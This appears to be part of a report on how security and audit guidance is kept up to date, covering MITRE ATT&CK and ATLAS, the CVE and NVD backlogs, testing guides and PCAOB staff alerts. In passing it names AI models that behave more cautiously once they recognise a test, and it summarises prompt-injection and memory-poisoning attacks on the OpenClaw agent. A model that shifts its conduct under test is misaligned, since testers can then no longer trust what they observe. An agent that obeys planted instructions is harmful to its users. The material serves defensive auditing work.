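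Frequent updating can also waste effort on advice that isn't changing. The Australian stroke team searched for evidence on every topic each month. *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?* covers 44 of those topics. By the time of the survey, the team had added new studies to 40, but had changed its recommendations on only eight and was revising them on six more. For spasticity, or muscle stiffness, the team assessed 104 studies and added 41 without changing the recommendation. Panel members favoured monthly searches in only 5% of their assessments and yearly searches in 30%.

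An update that changes nothing can still be useful, because readers learn that somebody has checked the guidance. A panel can also search for new evidence often on some topics and rarely on others, as the NICE researchers recommend. Republishing a text just to make it look current is harder to defend. According to *Updating MISEV*, two years after the last edition of MISEV, a set of research standards for the tiny particles that cells release, the board responsible for it wanted further updates, but only when progress in the field justified them, rather than on an arbitrary timetable.

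Checking recommendations often takes a lot of work, even if a panel rewrites only what has changed. The Spanish researchers spent 1,171 hours on their study, or about 47 hours for each outdated recommendation they found. They spent nearly half of that time on initially screening 39,136 references and matching the relevant ones to recommendations. One member of the stroke panel suggested a less laborious method for the slower topics, which was to ask the experts every quarter whether anything needed changing. The Spanish team had also asked experts, who suggested 189 references. Only 49 were relevant, but the literature search had missed 21 of them.

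## MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS: maintained catalogues of attack techniques

A panel has to weigh the evidence before changing the advice in a living guideline. Security specialists keep some of their knowledge in a simpler form, as catalogues of what attackers do. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains two of them. ATT&CK covers attacks on company networks, phones and industrial equipment, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. An auditor checking whether thieves could copy a developer's model would probably want both, because the model sits on an ordinary company network.

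### What an entry contains

ATT&CK grew out of exercises on part of MITRE's own network, in which one team imitated known hackers and another tried to detect them. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues explain in *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018) that the teams needed a common list of what real attackers did. MITRE published the list in May 2015, with 96 techniques. In MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the part of ATT&CK on company networks alone has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

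ATT&CK sorts techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's short-term goals, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. A technique is a way of reaching one of these goals, such as masquerading, which means making something malicious look legitimate. A sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. Each entry also has examples of attackers using the technique and links to mitigations, which are types of defence rather than named products. ATLAS also has tactics, techniques, sub-techniques and mitigations, along with case studies that break down an incident or demonstration into the techniques used.

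Every entry has an identifier. The technique Masquerading is T1036, and a sub-technique adds three digits to its parent's number. Tactic identifiers start with TA, and ATLAS identifiers start with AML. An auditor can cite the identifier and still find the entry after its name has changed. In September 2025, for instance, MITRE renamed the ATLAS technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", as developers moved from plugins to agents.

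### How a technique gets in

Anyone can propose a technique for ATT&CK. Under the rules in MITRE's *Contribute*, the proposer first searches the catalogue for entries that may already cover the behaviour. The proposer then describes the behaviour, cites evidence that real attackers have used it and explains how it differs from the closest existing entries. MITRE's staff decide what to do with each proposal. They add many to existing entries as extra detail, and leave some unanswered because they receive so many. MITRE publishes new content roughly every six months.

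MITRE rejects techniques that are hypothetical, have only worked in a laboratory, or have been used only by red teams (people hired to attack a system to test it). The policy used to be looser. In the 2020 revision of their paper, Strom and colleagues wrote that ATT&CK also drew on research into methods attackers were likely to adopt.

This process is much lighter than ISO's because it involves no national ballots, but a six-month cycle can still be slow. In November 2025, about two weeks after version 18 of ATT&CK came out, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which hackers had used its coding agent to do most of the work. The campaign entered the catalogue in version 19, at the end of April 2026, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026).

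### How entries change

Each entry has its own version number, separate from the number of the whole release. MITRE publishes a change log with every release, in one form for people and another for software. The kinds of change in the log call for different responses from an auditor who has already mapped findings to the catalogue, meaning that each finding cites an entry:

| Change | What MITRE has done | What the auditor should do |
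|---|---|---|
| Patch | Fixed a typo, link or similar detail | Nothing |
| Minor version, such as 1.0 to 1.1 | Added examples, references or advice on detection | Check whether the new examples include a method the audit didn't try |
| Major version, such as 1.0 to 2.0 | Changed the name, scope or tactic | Reread the entry and check that the finding still fits |
| Revocation | Replaced the entry with another | Move the finding to the new entry and compare their scope |
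| Deprecation | Withdrew the entry without replacing it | Keep the finding and mark the entry as withdrawn |
| Deletion | Removed the entry from the data | Cite the old release, where the text survives |
| New entry | Added a technique | State that the audit did not cover it |

MITRE removes deprecated entries from the website's menus and main chart but keeps them in the data. It also preserves old versions of the whole site, as its *Version History* shows, so a reader in 2026 can look up what an entry meant when an auditor cited it in 2022.

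The version numbers measure how much the text has changed, which may differ from how much the change matters to an audit. Moving a technique to a different tactic counts as a major change, though the attack and the test for it stay the same. Adding an example of attackers using the technique counts as a minor change, but the example may describe a method that gets past the defence the auditor tested. An auditor who filters the log for major changes would miss that example.

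### The split of Defense Evasion

The biggest ATT&CK revision of 2026 was to a tactic, although Strom and colleagues had expected tactics to stay fairly stable because attackers' goals rarely change. The Defense Evasion tactic had covered both hiding from security tools and switching them off. In version 19, released on 28 April, MITRE divided it into Stealth, which covers hiding, and Defense Impairment, which covers disabling or damaging defences. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April point to guidance on moving to the new tactics.

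The split helps defenders because the two problems call for different responses. When an attacker hides, the security tools still work and analysts have to search the tools' records, but if the attacker has broken the tools, the main sign may be that they have stopped producing records.

MITRE handled the identifiers less well. Defense Impairment got a new one, TA0112, but Stealth took over TA0005, which had belonged to Defense Evasion. Elastic sells security monitoring software, and its *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains the consequences for its customers. Each alert stores the identifiers that applied when it went off, so a search for TA0005 returns old alerts about any kind of evasion together with new ones about hiding only. If an auditor plotted those alerts over 2026, the number could fall in spring even though attackers hadn't changed their behavior.

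Most techniques kept their identifiers and moved to a new heading. The exception was Impair Defenses (T1562). MITRE merged it and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, T1685, and reissued the remaining sub-techniques under new numbers. It also published a crosswalk, a file listing where each item went, so software can do much of the conversion, but people still have to do the rest. For example, Elastic tells customers to review each of their own rules that is mapped only to the old tactic and decide whether it detects hiding or sabotage.

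Auditors should cite the release with every identifier, as in "TA0005 in version 18.1", because "TA0005" on its own has been ambiguous since April.

### A technique that came back

Version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, restored a technique that MITRE had deprecated for getting a malicious app onto a phone without using an official app store. The technique last appeared in version 11, which MITRE replaced in October 2022. Cybersecurity Help's *MITRE releases ATT&CK V18 with major updates* reports a similar case from 2025, when MITRE reinstated a mobile technique that it had deprecated in version 7.

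For almost four years, the current list of mobile techniques had no entry for this one. Audits based on that list were right about what they tested, but a reader today would wrongly take their claim to cover "all ATT&CK mobile techniques" to include it. An auditor who deleted the old mapping in 2022 has to rebuild it, while one who kept it and marked it as withdrawn can restore it after checking that the test still works on current phones.

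The return is also easy to overlook. The number of mobile techniques rose from 77 to 78 between versions 19 and 20, but the October notes have no heading for new mobile techniques because the returning technique wasn't new. The notes mention it in their introduction.

### Which conclusions need another look?

Suppose that in March 2026 an auditor reports on whether an AI developer would notice somebody trying to steal its model. The auditor cites version 18.1 of ATT&CK and tries 20 techniques listed under Defense Evasion. The developer's staff detect 16 of them. Version 19 comes out in April, and the auditor checks each of the 20 identifiers against the change log. This check is quicker because the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre that works with companies, publishes comparisons showing the old and new values of every changed field.

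The finding on masquerading survives. T1036 has moved to Stealth, so the auditor changes the heading and nothing else.

The finding on disabling security tools needs more work. It cited T1562.001, which is now part of T1685. But T1685 also includes the former T1562.006, which covers blocking the signals that defenders rely on, and the auditor never tried that. Just changing the number would overstate what the audit tested.

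Another finding cited T1211, on exploiting software flaws to get past defences. MITRE has narrowed this entry to exploiting flaws to hide, and added T1687 for exploiting flaws to damage defences. The auditor has to check the notes to see which of the two the test imitated. The other was probably not tested, and the report should say so.

The summary figure also needs recalculating. Suppose 12 of the 20 techniques now belong under Stealth, where staff detected 11, and eight belong under Defense Impairment, where they detected five. The original detection rate of 80% becomes 92% for hiding and 63% for sabotage. The March figure was correct, but it concealed a weakness that the developer ought to fix. (Real totals would be messier, because some techniques now fall under both tactics and a few have moved elsewhere.)

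Only the gaps required new testing. The auditor would not have learned from this exercise about changes at the developer, such as new monitoring software, which could make the March results out of date even if ATT&CK stayed the same.

Someone has to repeat this work for every release. ATT&CK gets two major versions a year, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense has to revise its published mappings between ATT&CK and common security controls. MITRE's own catalogues can also become inconsistent with each other. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for release 2026.07, still links its Defense Evasion tactic to TA0005 in ATT&CK. The link is still reasonable for most purposes, because ATLAS defines the tactic as avoiding detection. But one technique under it involves changing an AI agent's settings, which can switch off the agent's security features, and ATT&CK's new scheme would class that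 as Defense Impairment.

### ATLAS, from 2020 to monthly releases

ATLAS dates from October 2020, when it was called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE opened its website in June 2021 with a catalogue largely built on ATT&CK, from which it had imported 14 of the 16 tactics, according to MITRE (2021). The catalogue has since grown quickly:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
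|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | not counted | not counted |

The first two rows come from MITRE's release notes. The last comes from AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived index of MITRE's data file. Other counts are less reliable. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 84 techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0 (November 2025). LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives the same figures for version 5.4.0, although Vectra AI says that version included additions. Anyone who needs a number for an audit report should count the entries in the data file for the release they used.

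The September 2025 release was a turning point for two reasons. MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, to add 15 techniques and sub-techniques. Most of them concern agents, including ways to plant false information in an agent's memory and to steal data through the tools it can use. The same release introduced "technique maturity", which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define as the level of evidence behind a technique's use:

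- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Techniques in the first two groups would not qualify for ATT&CK. Including them makes sense for AI because researchers often publish an attack before criminals adopt it, and an auditor would want to know about it in the meantime. A technique's change from Demonstrated to Realized would also be a good trigger for reviewing the part of an audit manual that covers it.

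A technique's maturity level reflects the evidence MITRE has of attackers using it, rather than how difficult or likely it is. Reading a target company's conference papers to learn about its models, for example, is rated only Feasible, although it is easy to do. MITRE itself has used maturity as a rough proxy for likelihood, but the levels seem to depend too much on what people report to be used this way.

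The data file also omits the date when somebody last checked each entry against the evidence, which the better living guidelines include. Entries have a modification date, but the first seven techniques and sub-techniques in the file all have the same one, 27 May 2026, which looks more like a bulk edit than seven separate reviews.

MITRE issued 18 updates to ATLAS between June 2021 and October 2025, with gaps of up to seven months. By May 2026 it had switched to monthly releases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced the change and described a new process for submitting techniques, mitigations and case studies, as well as a "Rapid Response Report" for urgent incidents.

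The first of these was almost certainly the report on OpenClaw that MITRE (2026) published on 9 February. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can act across its users' systems without continuous supervision. Security researchers had reported four problems with it in ten days:

- On 25 January, one found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the public internet, exposing passwords for other services.
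- On 26 January, others showed that an add-on from a sharing site could contain hidden malicious instructions.
- On 1 February, another reported a flaw through which a single click on a link could hand over the user's computer.
- On 3 February, a security company showed that instructions hidden in a web page could give an outsider lasting control of the agent.

MITRE's report came out six days after the last of these. It broke each case into ATLAS techniques, identified seven new ones and suggested mitigations. For three techniques, the mitigation was listed as "Still Under Investigation". MITRE was right to publish these gaps, because defenders could act on the rest immediately and would know where advice was still missing. The report resembles WHO's emergency interim guidance in this respect, but MITRE could attach it to an existing catalogue. Several of the techniques it lists, such as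 poisoning an agent's memory, had been in ATLAS since September.

Six days is very fast, partly because the standard of evidence was low. All four cases came from researchers, and ATT&CK would not have accepted most of them. Describing a demonstrated attack is also much easier than establishing that a defence works, and the report was incomplete on the latter.

Monthly releases also have a drawback, because two or three new versions of ATLAS will come out during a ten-week audit. The auditor could finish on the version they started with, then use the change logs to list anything important that appeared in the meantime.

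### What a catalogue leaves out

The most common misuse of ATT&CK is to treat it as a scorecard. A company counts the techniques for which it has a detection rule and reports 90% "coverage". Strom and colleagues warned that the catalogue isn't a checklist and that covering every technique is unrealistic. In their example, a rule may detect one command for looking up a computer's network settings, while the attacker uses another command with the same result. The company can then miss the attack even though it has a rule for the technique. Some techniques also look so much like normal work that an alert for every use would be useless.

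Case studies listed in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* support the warning. One examined 144 Windows detection rules and concluded that mapping them to ATT&CK did not show how deep or good the coverage was. An auditor should therefore record the specific method tried against each technique and the result. The catalogue helps auditors find questions they would otherwise have forgotten.

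A harder objection to answer is that contributors influence what the catalogues include. ATT&CK's long list of contributors includes many security companies, and Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their help with ATLAS, among them CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Microsoft and several banks. Security companies see the attacks their own products can observe, and they benefit when a catalogue highlights problems they sell solutions to. Zenity, for example, which helped with the agent techniques, clearly has both expertise and a commercial interest in them.

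MITRE has some protections against this. Its staff make the decisions, ATT&CK gives priority to contributions backed by clear public references, and contributors' names are public. MITRE (2026) also announced an independent advisory council for ATT&CK in February. These measures make it difficult for a company to get a bogus technique accepted, but they do less about attacks that no contributor is looking for. A small AI developer without a commercial monitoring service may be exposed to those attacks.

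The catalogues also depend on what victims disclose. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of incidents are never made public. MITRE therefore accepts some circumstantial evidence from unreported incidents and leaves out details that could embarrass the victim. ATLAS also has a system for sharing incidents, and its Feasible level includes attacks that nobody has yet used in a real incident. These measures are a reasonable response for attacks by outsiders.

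Neither catalogue helps with harm that starts with the model. Both describe an adversary attacking a system, and every tactic description in the ATLAS data file begins with what "the adversary" is trying to do. A model that recognises a test and behaves more cautiously is not being attacked, so it has no obvious place in either catalogue. Auditors would need a separate catalogue of the ways models mislead the people testing them. It could borrow ATLAS's identifiers and maturity levels, though the "Realized" level would need a new definition, such as that a model has shown the behaviour outside an experiment.

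## Vulnerability databases and security testing guides: backlogs and neglect

The part of ATT&CK on company networks has about 700 entries, few enough for one team to keep in order. In autumn 2026 the public list of software flaws grew by more than 700 entries every two days. An auditor checking an AI developer's security relies on this list, on a database that adds analysis of its entries, and on guides to testing for flaws. Most of these have been hard to keep up to date.

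### One flaw, four texts

Suppose a researcher finds that an outsider can read an AI developer's files by typing database commands into the search box of a web page for managing training jobs.

The flaw gets a number on the list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which MITRE runs for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The developer, the auditor and the maker of the software can use the number to confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. CVE has to add entries every day but seldom has to rewrite old ones.

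The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then copies the entry into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where analysts may add a severity score and a list of affected products. Companies' scanning software uses these details to identify machines that need fixing. The analysis is urgent because attackers can read the entry too. Analysts may also have to redo their work when new facts come out.

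MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a taxonomy of the mistakes that cause flaws. The faulty search box is an example of CWE-89, SQL injection (SQL is a language for querying databases). A taxonomy should change slowly, because moving the boundary between two types means either reclassifying old flaws or no longer being able to compare one year with another. MITRE usually releases a few versions a year. In November 2024 it added an entry for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a language model. The term had been in use for about two years.

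Finally, the Web Security Testing Guide explains what a tester should type into the search box and how to interpret the response. Its publisher, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), is a non-profit that relies heavily on volunteers. The guide can change less often than the list because new SQL injection flaws don't make its instructions out of date, though a new kind of web software might.

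AI auditing could use the same division. A report that a particular prompt got past one model's safeguards should go on a list the same day, even if no panel has yet decided whether the audit manual needs a new test.

### Shared intake, central analysis

The CVE programme handles the volume of new flaws by dividing the work among many organisations. CERT-EU's *CVE* explains that MITRE relies on CVE Numbering Authorities to assign identifiers. There are more than 400 of these authorities, many of them software companies that number the flaws in their own products. Organisations called Roots supervise groups of authorities, and an authority of last resort handles flaws that no other authority covers. When the number of flaws grows, the programme can recruit more authorities.

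The records are uneven as a result. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for April describe an authority that assigned new numbers to flaws other authorities had already numbered, then withdrew the duplicates after its Root contacted it. Starks (2026) reports a more persistent problem in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*. Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on software identifiers, said that a huge and growing share of new records don't identify the affected software in machine-readable form. A scanner can't match such a record to a company's products unless somebody adds the missing identifier.

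NVD used to fill it, with one team that aimed to analyse every flaw on the list. In February 2024 that work slowed sharply. The security company VulnCheck counted 12,720 flaws added between 12 February and mid-May, and NIST had not analysed 11,885 (93%) of them. By late September the backlog had grown to 18,358, or 72% of the flaws added since February. NIST had hired a contractor and hoped to clear the backlog by the end of that month, but later admitted this was too optimistic.

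NIST worked faster but still fell behind. NIST (2026) reports that it analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but about 48,000 new ones appeared. It also says submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. That is probably a mistake, since the public totals went from about 18,000 to 48,000, which is a rise *to* 263% of the 2020 level. Even the smaller increase means a lot of work, because the team has to look at each flaw.

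The volume then rose much faster. More than 67,000 flaws had appeared in 2026 by 18 September (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*), and one forecast put the year's total at 96,000. Two months later the count had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), more than double the total for 2025 (Jørgenrud, 2026, *Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert*). If the two counts are comparable, roughly 540 flaws a day arrived between mid-September and mid-November, compared with the about 115 a day that NIST analysed in its record year.

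### NVD's triage policy

On 15 April 2026, NIST gave up trying to analyse everything. Its new policy makes several changes:

- Analysts work first on flaws that meet set criteria, such as those in critical software. NIST also continues to prioritise flaws that attackers are known to have used.
- Other flaws still appear in the database, but with a label saying that NIST has not scheduled them for immediate analysis.
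- NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one.
- Analysts return to a modified record only if they know that the change materially affects their analysis.
- Unanalysed flaws published before 1 March 2026 move to a "Not Scheduled" category.

The last change removed the backlog mostly by relabelling unanalysed flaws. But NIST was open about this, and the label is useful because readers can see from it that nobody at NVD has analysed the flaw, which an empty field would not make clear.

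There is good evidence for triage. Cisco's security research unit, Talos, found that the number of published flaws had risen 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks rose only 37%. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, gives an example from Microsoft, which published 1,415 security advisories in October. Attackers had already exploited one of those flaws. Talos attributes the surge to AI models searching old code, and expects it to level off when they have worked through it. (Cisco sells products for protecting systems that companies haven't yet patched, and the Talos post recommends two of them.)

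Even so, a flaw goes on the list of exploited flaws only after somebody has been attacked. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some dangerous flaws, and invites users to email requests for analysis, which it will schedule as resources allow. A large company with a security team can send such requests, but a small AI developer may not know that it needs to.

I find the change to severity scores more worrying for auditors. The numbering authority is often the company that made the flawed software, so the only score a reader sees may be the company's own. Some companies will be tempted to play down their flaws, and even honest companies can score similar flaws differently. NVD's second score did duplicate work, as NIST says, but it also gave readers an independent check.

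Suppose an audit criterion requires an AI developer to fix every flaw that NVD rates "critical" within 30 days. If NIST no longer rates a flaw, the criterion doesn't require the developer to fix it, although the flaw is just as dangerous. The criterion should specify what happens when a rating is missing. It could use the numbering authority's score or, if there is none, require the auditor to assess the flaw.

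As with ATLAS, a recent modification date doesn't mean that someone has checked the record. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for January describe a plan to standardize the date format in old records, which would make many of them appear modified even though their meaning stayed the same.

NIST and CISA are both trying to improve the vulnerability databases. In August 2026 NIST asked for ideas on using AI to fix NVD, with a deadline of 13 October (todb, 2026, *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management*). AI could plausibly do much of the routine matching of flaws to products, and it would be odd to leave that work to people when AI finds so many of the flaws. In September CISA published a framework for better CVE records. Mascellino reports that the framework suggests metrics, such as how often records need correcting, but sets no targets or deadlines. Caitlin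 Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that the CVE programme could already calculate many of these metrics but doesn't publish them.

### The contract that nearly ran out

CVE's shared intake still depends on central services, which nearly stopped in April 2025. Yosry Barsoum, a vice president at MITRE, warned the programme's board that government funding was about to run out. He expected damage to national vulnerability databases, security tools, responses to attacks and critical infrastructure. MITRE said the website would stay up but would add no new flaws after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). People looking up old flaws would not have noticed that the list was falling further behind each day.

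CISA extended MITRE's CVE contract by 11 months on the night of 15 April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). It used an option already in the contract, which was worth $57.8 million and allowed extensions until March 2026, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*. So CISA had the legal means to continue all along, but nobody had committed the money until the last night.

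By then, others had begun preparing alternatives. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reports plans for a non-profit to take over MITRE's work, as well as a decentralised numbering system from Luxembourg's computer incident centre. VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped. These precautions were sensible, but competing lists could give one flaw several numbers, which is the problem CVE exists to prevent.

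### How CVE is funded and governed now

The funding now looks safer. CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract, and the programme seems to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Pete Allor, a board member who also co-founded the CVE Foundation, said that CVE used to compete with other projects for leftover money.

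Outsiders can't check how secure the arrangement is because the contract is secret. MITRE has repeatedly refused to show it even to a member of the programme's board. At the January meeting, members heard only that there was no "funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond then. The 24-member board mainly gives advice, and MITRE makes the final decisions about how the programme runs.

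The US government has been CVE's only funder throughout its history, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*, which wants other countries to share the cost and the control. CISA argues that it should stay in charge because private organisations would have conflicts of interest. (Who should maintain AI audit guidance is a question for a later section.)

Congress may settle part of this. A proposal reported in June would write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). In August, officials warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law could protect the programme from another missed renewal, but if it also fixed the format of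 a record, changing a field might require new legislation.

### Testing guides

CVE and NVD fell behind in public, because anyone could count the unanalysed flaws. A testing guide can go out of date without anyone noticing. The table shows the state of five security guides at the end of 2025:

| Guide | Editions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-115 | September 2008 | Stalled, with no revision in 17 years |
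| Penetration Testing Execution Standard | Version 1.0, with the front page last edited in August 2014 | Stalled, with version 2.0 promised but not published |
| OWASP Web Security Testing Guide | 2004, 2006, 2008, 2014, April 2020, December 2020 | Working text maintained, but no numbered edition in five years |
| OWASP Top 10 for language model applications | August 2023, October 2023, November 2024 | Maintained |
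| OWASP AI Testing Guide | November 2025 | New, with no record of revision |

NIST SP 800-115 is a general guide to testing an organisation's security. Its advice on planning a test, agreeing limits with the client and reporting the results is still sound. The technical material has aged much worse. An appendix recommends BackTrack, a collection of testing tools that its makers replaced with Kali Linux in 2013.

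A group of practitioners wrote the Penetration Testing Execution Standard to establish a common description of a penetration test, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. It covers the whole job, from the first conversation with a client to the final report. The group published it on a wiki, which is easy to edit, but the standard is still out of date.

The last numbered edition of the Web Security Testing Guide, version 4.2, dates from 2020, but volunteers have kept editing the guide on GitHub, and OWASP publishes the working text online. Testers can therefore choose between the stable edition and a newer text that may change during an audit. As with ATT&CK, auditors should cite the version along with the identifier. The guide recommends a form such as "WSTG-v42-INFO-02".

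OWASP has also reused numbers in its Top 10 for language model applications. LLM07 meant insecure plugin design in the 2023 list, but in the edition published in November 2024 it means leakage of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. The quick revision was still worthwhile, because the newer list includes risks that became more important as developers connected models to their own databases. But it is a list of risks to consider, and auditors also need instructions for testing for them.

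The AI Testing Guide provides such instructions, with separate tests for the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. One of its leaders, Matteo Meucci, brings useful experience from leading several editions of the web guide. It is too early to say whether OWASP will keep the new guide current. The web guide is a mixed precedent, with gaps of about six years before both the 2014 edition and the first 2020 edition.

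### Permission to update, and the means to do it

NIST could have revised SP 800-115 at any time since 2008. It had already replaced an earlier testing guide from 2003, and it employs many people who understand the subject. A rich institution can neglect a document just as a group of volunteers can, if nobody is assigned to revise it. NVD did have a team assigned to the work, but the team had far too much to do.

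An AI audit manual described as "living" should therefore name the people who will revise it, how much of their time is funded, and when the funding ends. It should also estimate how many reports they can handle in a month and state what they will leave undone if more arrive. NIST decided this two years after its backlog began, but a manual's publisher could do so before the first edition.

Neglected guides also keep their authority for a long time. Version 3.2.1 of the payment card industry's security standard named SP 800-115 as an example of an accepted approach to penetration testing. That version remained in force until March 2024, when the guide was more than 15 years old. A company could satisfy that part of the standard by following the guide, even though it said little about the systems the company was likely to be using.

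An expiry date would make such neglect visible. Under a six-year limit like the one on ISO's Publicly Available Specifications, SP 800-115 would have lapsed in 2014 unless NIST had reviewed it and decided what to keep.

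## Interim guidance in financial auditing

Auditors know from an expiry date how long they can rely on a text. Financial auditors also know how much authority the text has, because their regulators and professional bodies publish documents of different ranks. Staff at these organizations can warn about a new problem within days, while a binding standard on the same problem may take years.

Three bodies write most of the documents discussed here. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises, sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States and inspects their auditors. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, sets standards for most other American audits. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that countries can adopt.

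### Five kinds of text

The PCAOB's documents fall into five kinds:

| Text | Who writes it | Consultation | What the auditor must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The Board, with the SEC's approval | Public comment, first to the Board and then to the SEC | Comply |
| Interpretation | The AICPA, whose texts the Board adopted in 2003 | None when the Board adopted them | Consider it, and be ready to explain any departure |
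| Staff guidance | PCAOB staff | None required | Follow the standard, as the guidance adds no duty |
| Practice alert | PCAOB staff | None required | Apply existing standards to the new risk |
| Illustrative material, such as a sample report | PCAOB staff | None required | Adapt it or write something else |

The SEC explains that a firm that breaks a standard may face a disciplinary hearing. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Interpretations*, an auditor who doesn't apply a relevant interpretation should be prepared to explain how the audit met the underlying standard in another way. The last three kinds of guidance have the same low rank. The PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* describes them as the views of staff and "not rules, policies, or statements of the Board". An alert differs from other staff guidance mainly because it responds to a new or noteworthy risk rather than a new standard.

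The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board also consults at length. For one proposed change to its standards on reports about matters other than accounts, the AICPA promised at least 120 days for comments and expected to adopt the text the following year. Its "interpretive publications" rank below the standards, but auditors must consider them. Practice aids and articles rank lower still and have no official authority.

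An IAASB standard contains requirements and "application material". The auditor has to understand both, but only the requirements are binding. The IAASB also issues practice notes, which add no requirements, and its staff publish alerts without a board vote.

A document's name doesn't reliably show how much authority it has. Auditors must consider a sample report printed as an exhibit to an AICPA standard, because it is an interpretive publication, but they may ignore a sample report from PCAOB staff. A publisher of AI audit guidance could avoid this confusion by stating on the first page of each document who approved it and what an auditor who disagrees with it must do.

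### From an alert to a standard

In 2007 many banks held mortgage investments that had almost stopped trading, so they had no reliable market price. On 10 December PCAOB staff issued Practice Alert No. 2, on auditing the value of financial instruments and using specialists. The alert restated what existing standards required of auditors when a company estimated a price, and added no new requirements.

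Staff issued another alert in December 2008, on the economic crisis in general, and returned to valuation in an alert on 21 April 2009. The April alert came 12 days after accounting rule-makers changed their advice on valuing assets in inactive markets.

The binding rules took much longer. PCAOB staff published consultation papers in 2014 and 2015, the Board proposed new standards in June 2017 and adopted them in December 2018, and the SEC approved them in July 2019. The next month, staff published four guidance documents to help auditors prepare, as Radical Compliance's *New PCAOB Guidance on Estimates, Specialists* (2019) reports. The standards applied to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020, 13 years after the alert.

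The PCAOB still has Alert No. 2 on its list, with no note beside it that the Board has replaced the standards the alert explained.

Other risks have followed different timetables:

| Risk | First PCAOB staff text | Binding change |
|---|---|---|
| Investments that are hard to value | December 2007 | Years ending from December 2020 |
| Electronic evidence that originates outside the company | October 2021 | Years beginning from December 2025 |
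| Companies that may not survive another year | September 2014 | None by early December 2026 |

The second row concerns documents such as bank confirmations that a company receives electronically and passes to its auditor. Staff published advice on external evidence before the Board made a specific rule, then published more advice on applying that rule. GRIP's *PCAOB issues guidance on evaluating reliability of electronic audit evidence* describes the later advice. Staff guidance can therefore still be necessary after a standard exists.

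For the risk in the third row, which auditors call going concern, the PCAOB has an alert from 2014 and a project on its current agenda, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The IAASB moved faster, with a staff alert in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and a revised standard in April 2025 that applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Earlier corporate collapses were already a reason to revise the standard, and the pandemic made revision more urgent.

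Guidance on auditors' use of AI is still advisory. PCAOB staff published observations on generative AI in July 2024, and Britain's audit regulator issued guidance with a worked example in June 2025. In 2026 the AICPA added a practice aid on AI in both financial reporting and auditing. Prickett (2026), in *Compliance urged to respond to consultation on modernizing international audit standards*, reports that the IAASB is consulting on changes to three of its binding standards. These are almost certainly the standards on audit evidence, risk responses and analytical procedures, which the board had decided to revise together. The board proposed a new evidence standard in October 2022 but held it back for the joint revision.

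PCAOB staff issued 15 numbered practice alerts between July 2006 and October 2017 and none in the next nine years. They have used other series instead, including "Spotlight", which the PCAOB keeps on a different page. An auditor who watched only the list of alerts would have missed the staff's advice on the pandemic and generative AI.

### "Interim" standards that lasted two decades

Congress created the PCAOB after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. When it opened in 2003, it had no audit standards of its own and needed rules within months. That April it adopted the AICPA's existing standards on auditing, attestation, quality control, ethics and independence (reprinted in AICPA, 2004). It adopted the auditing standards on an "initial, transitional basis" (Federal Register, 2004) and promised to decide later whether to keep, change or repeal them.

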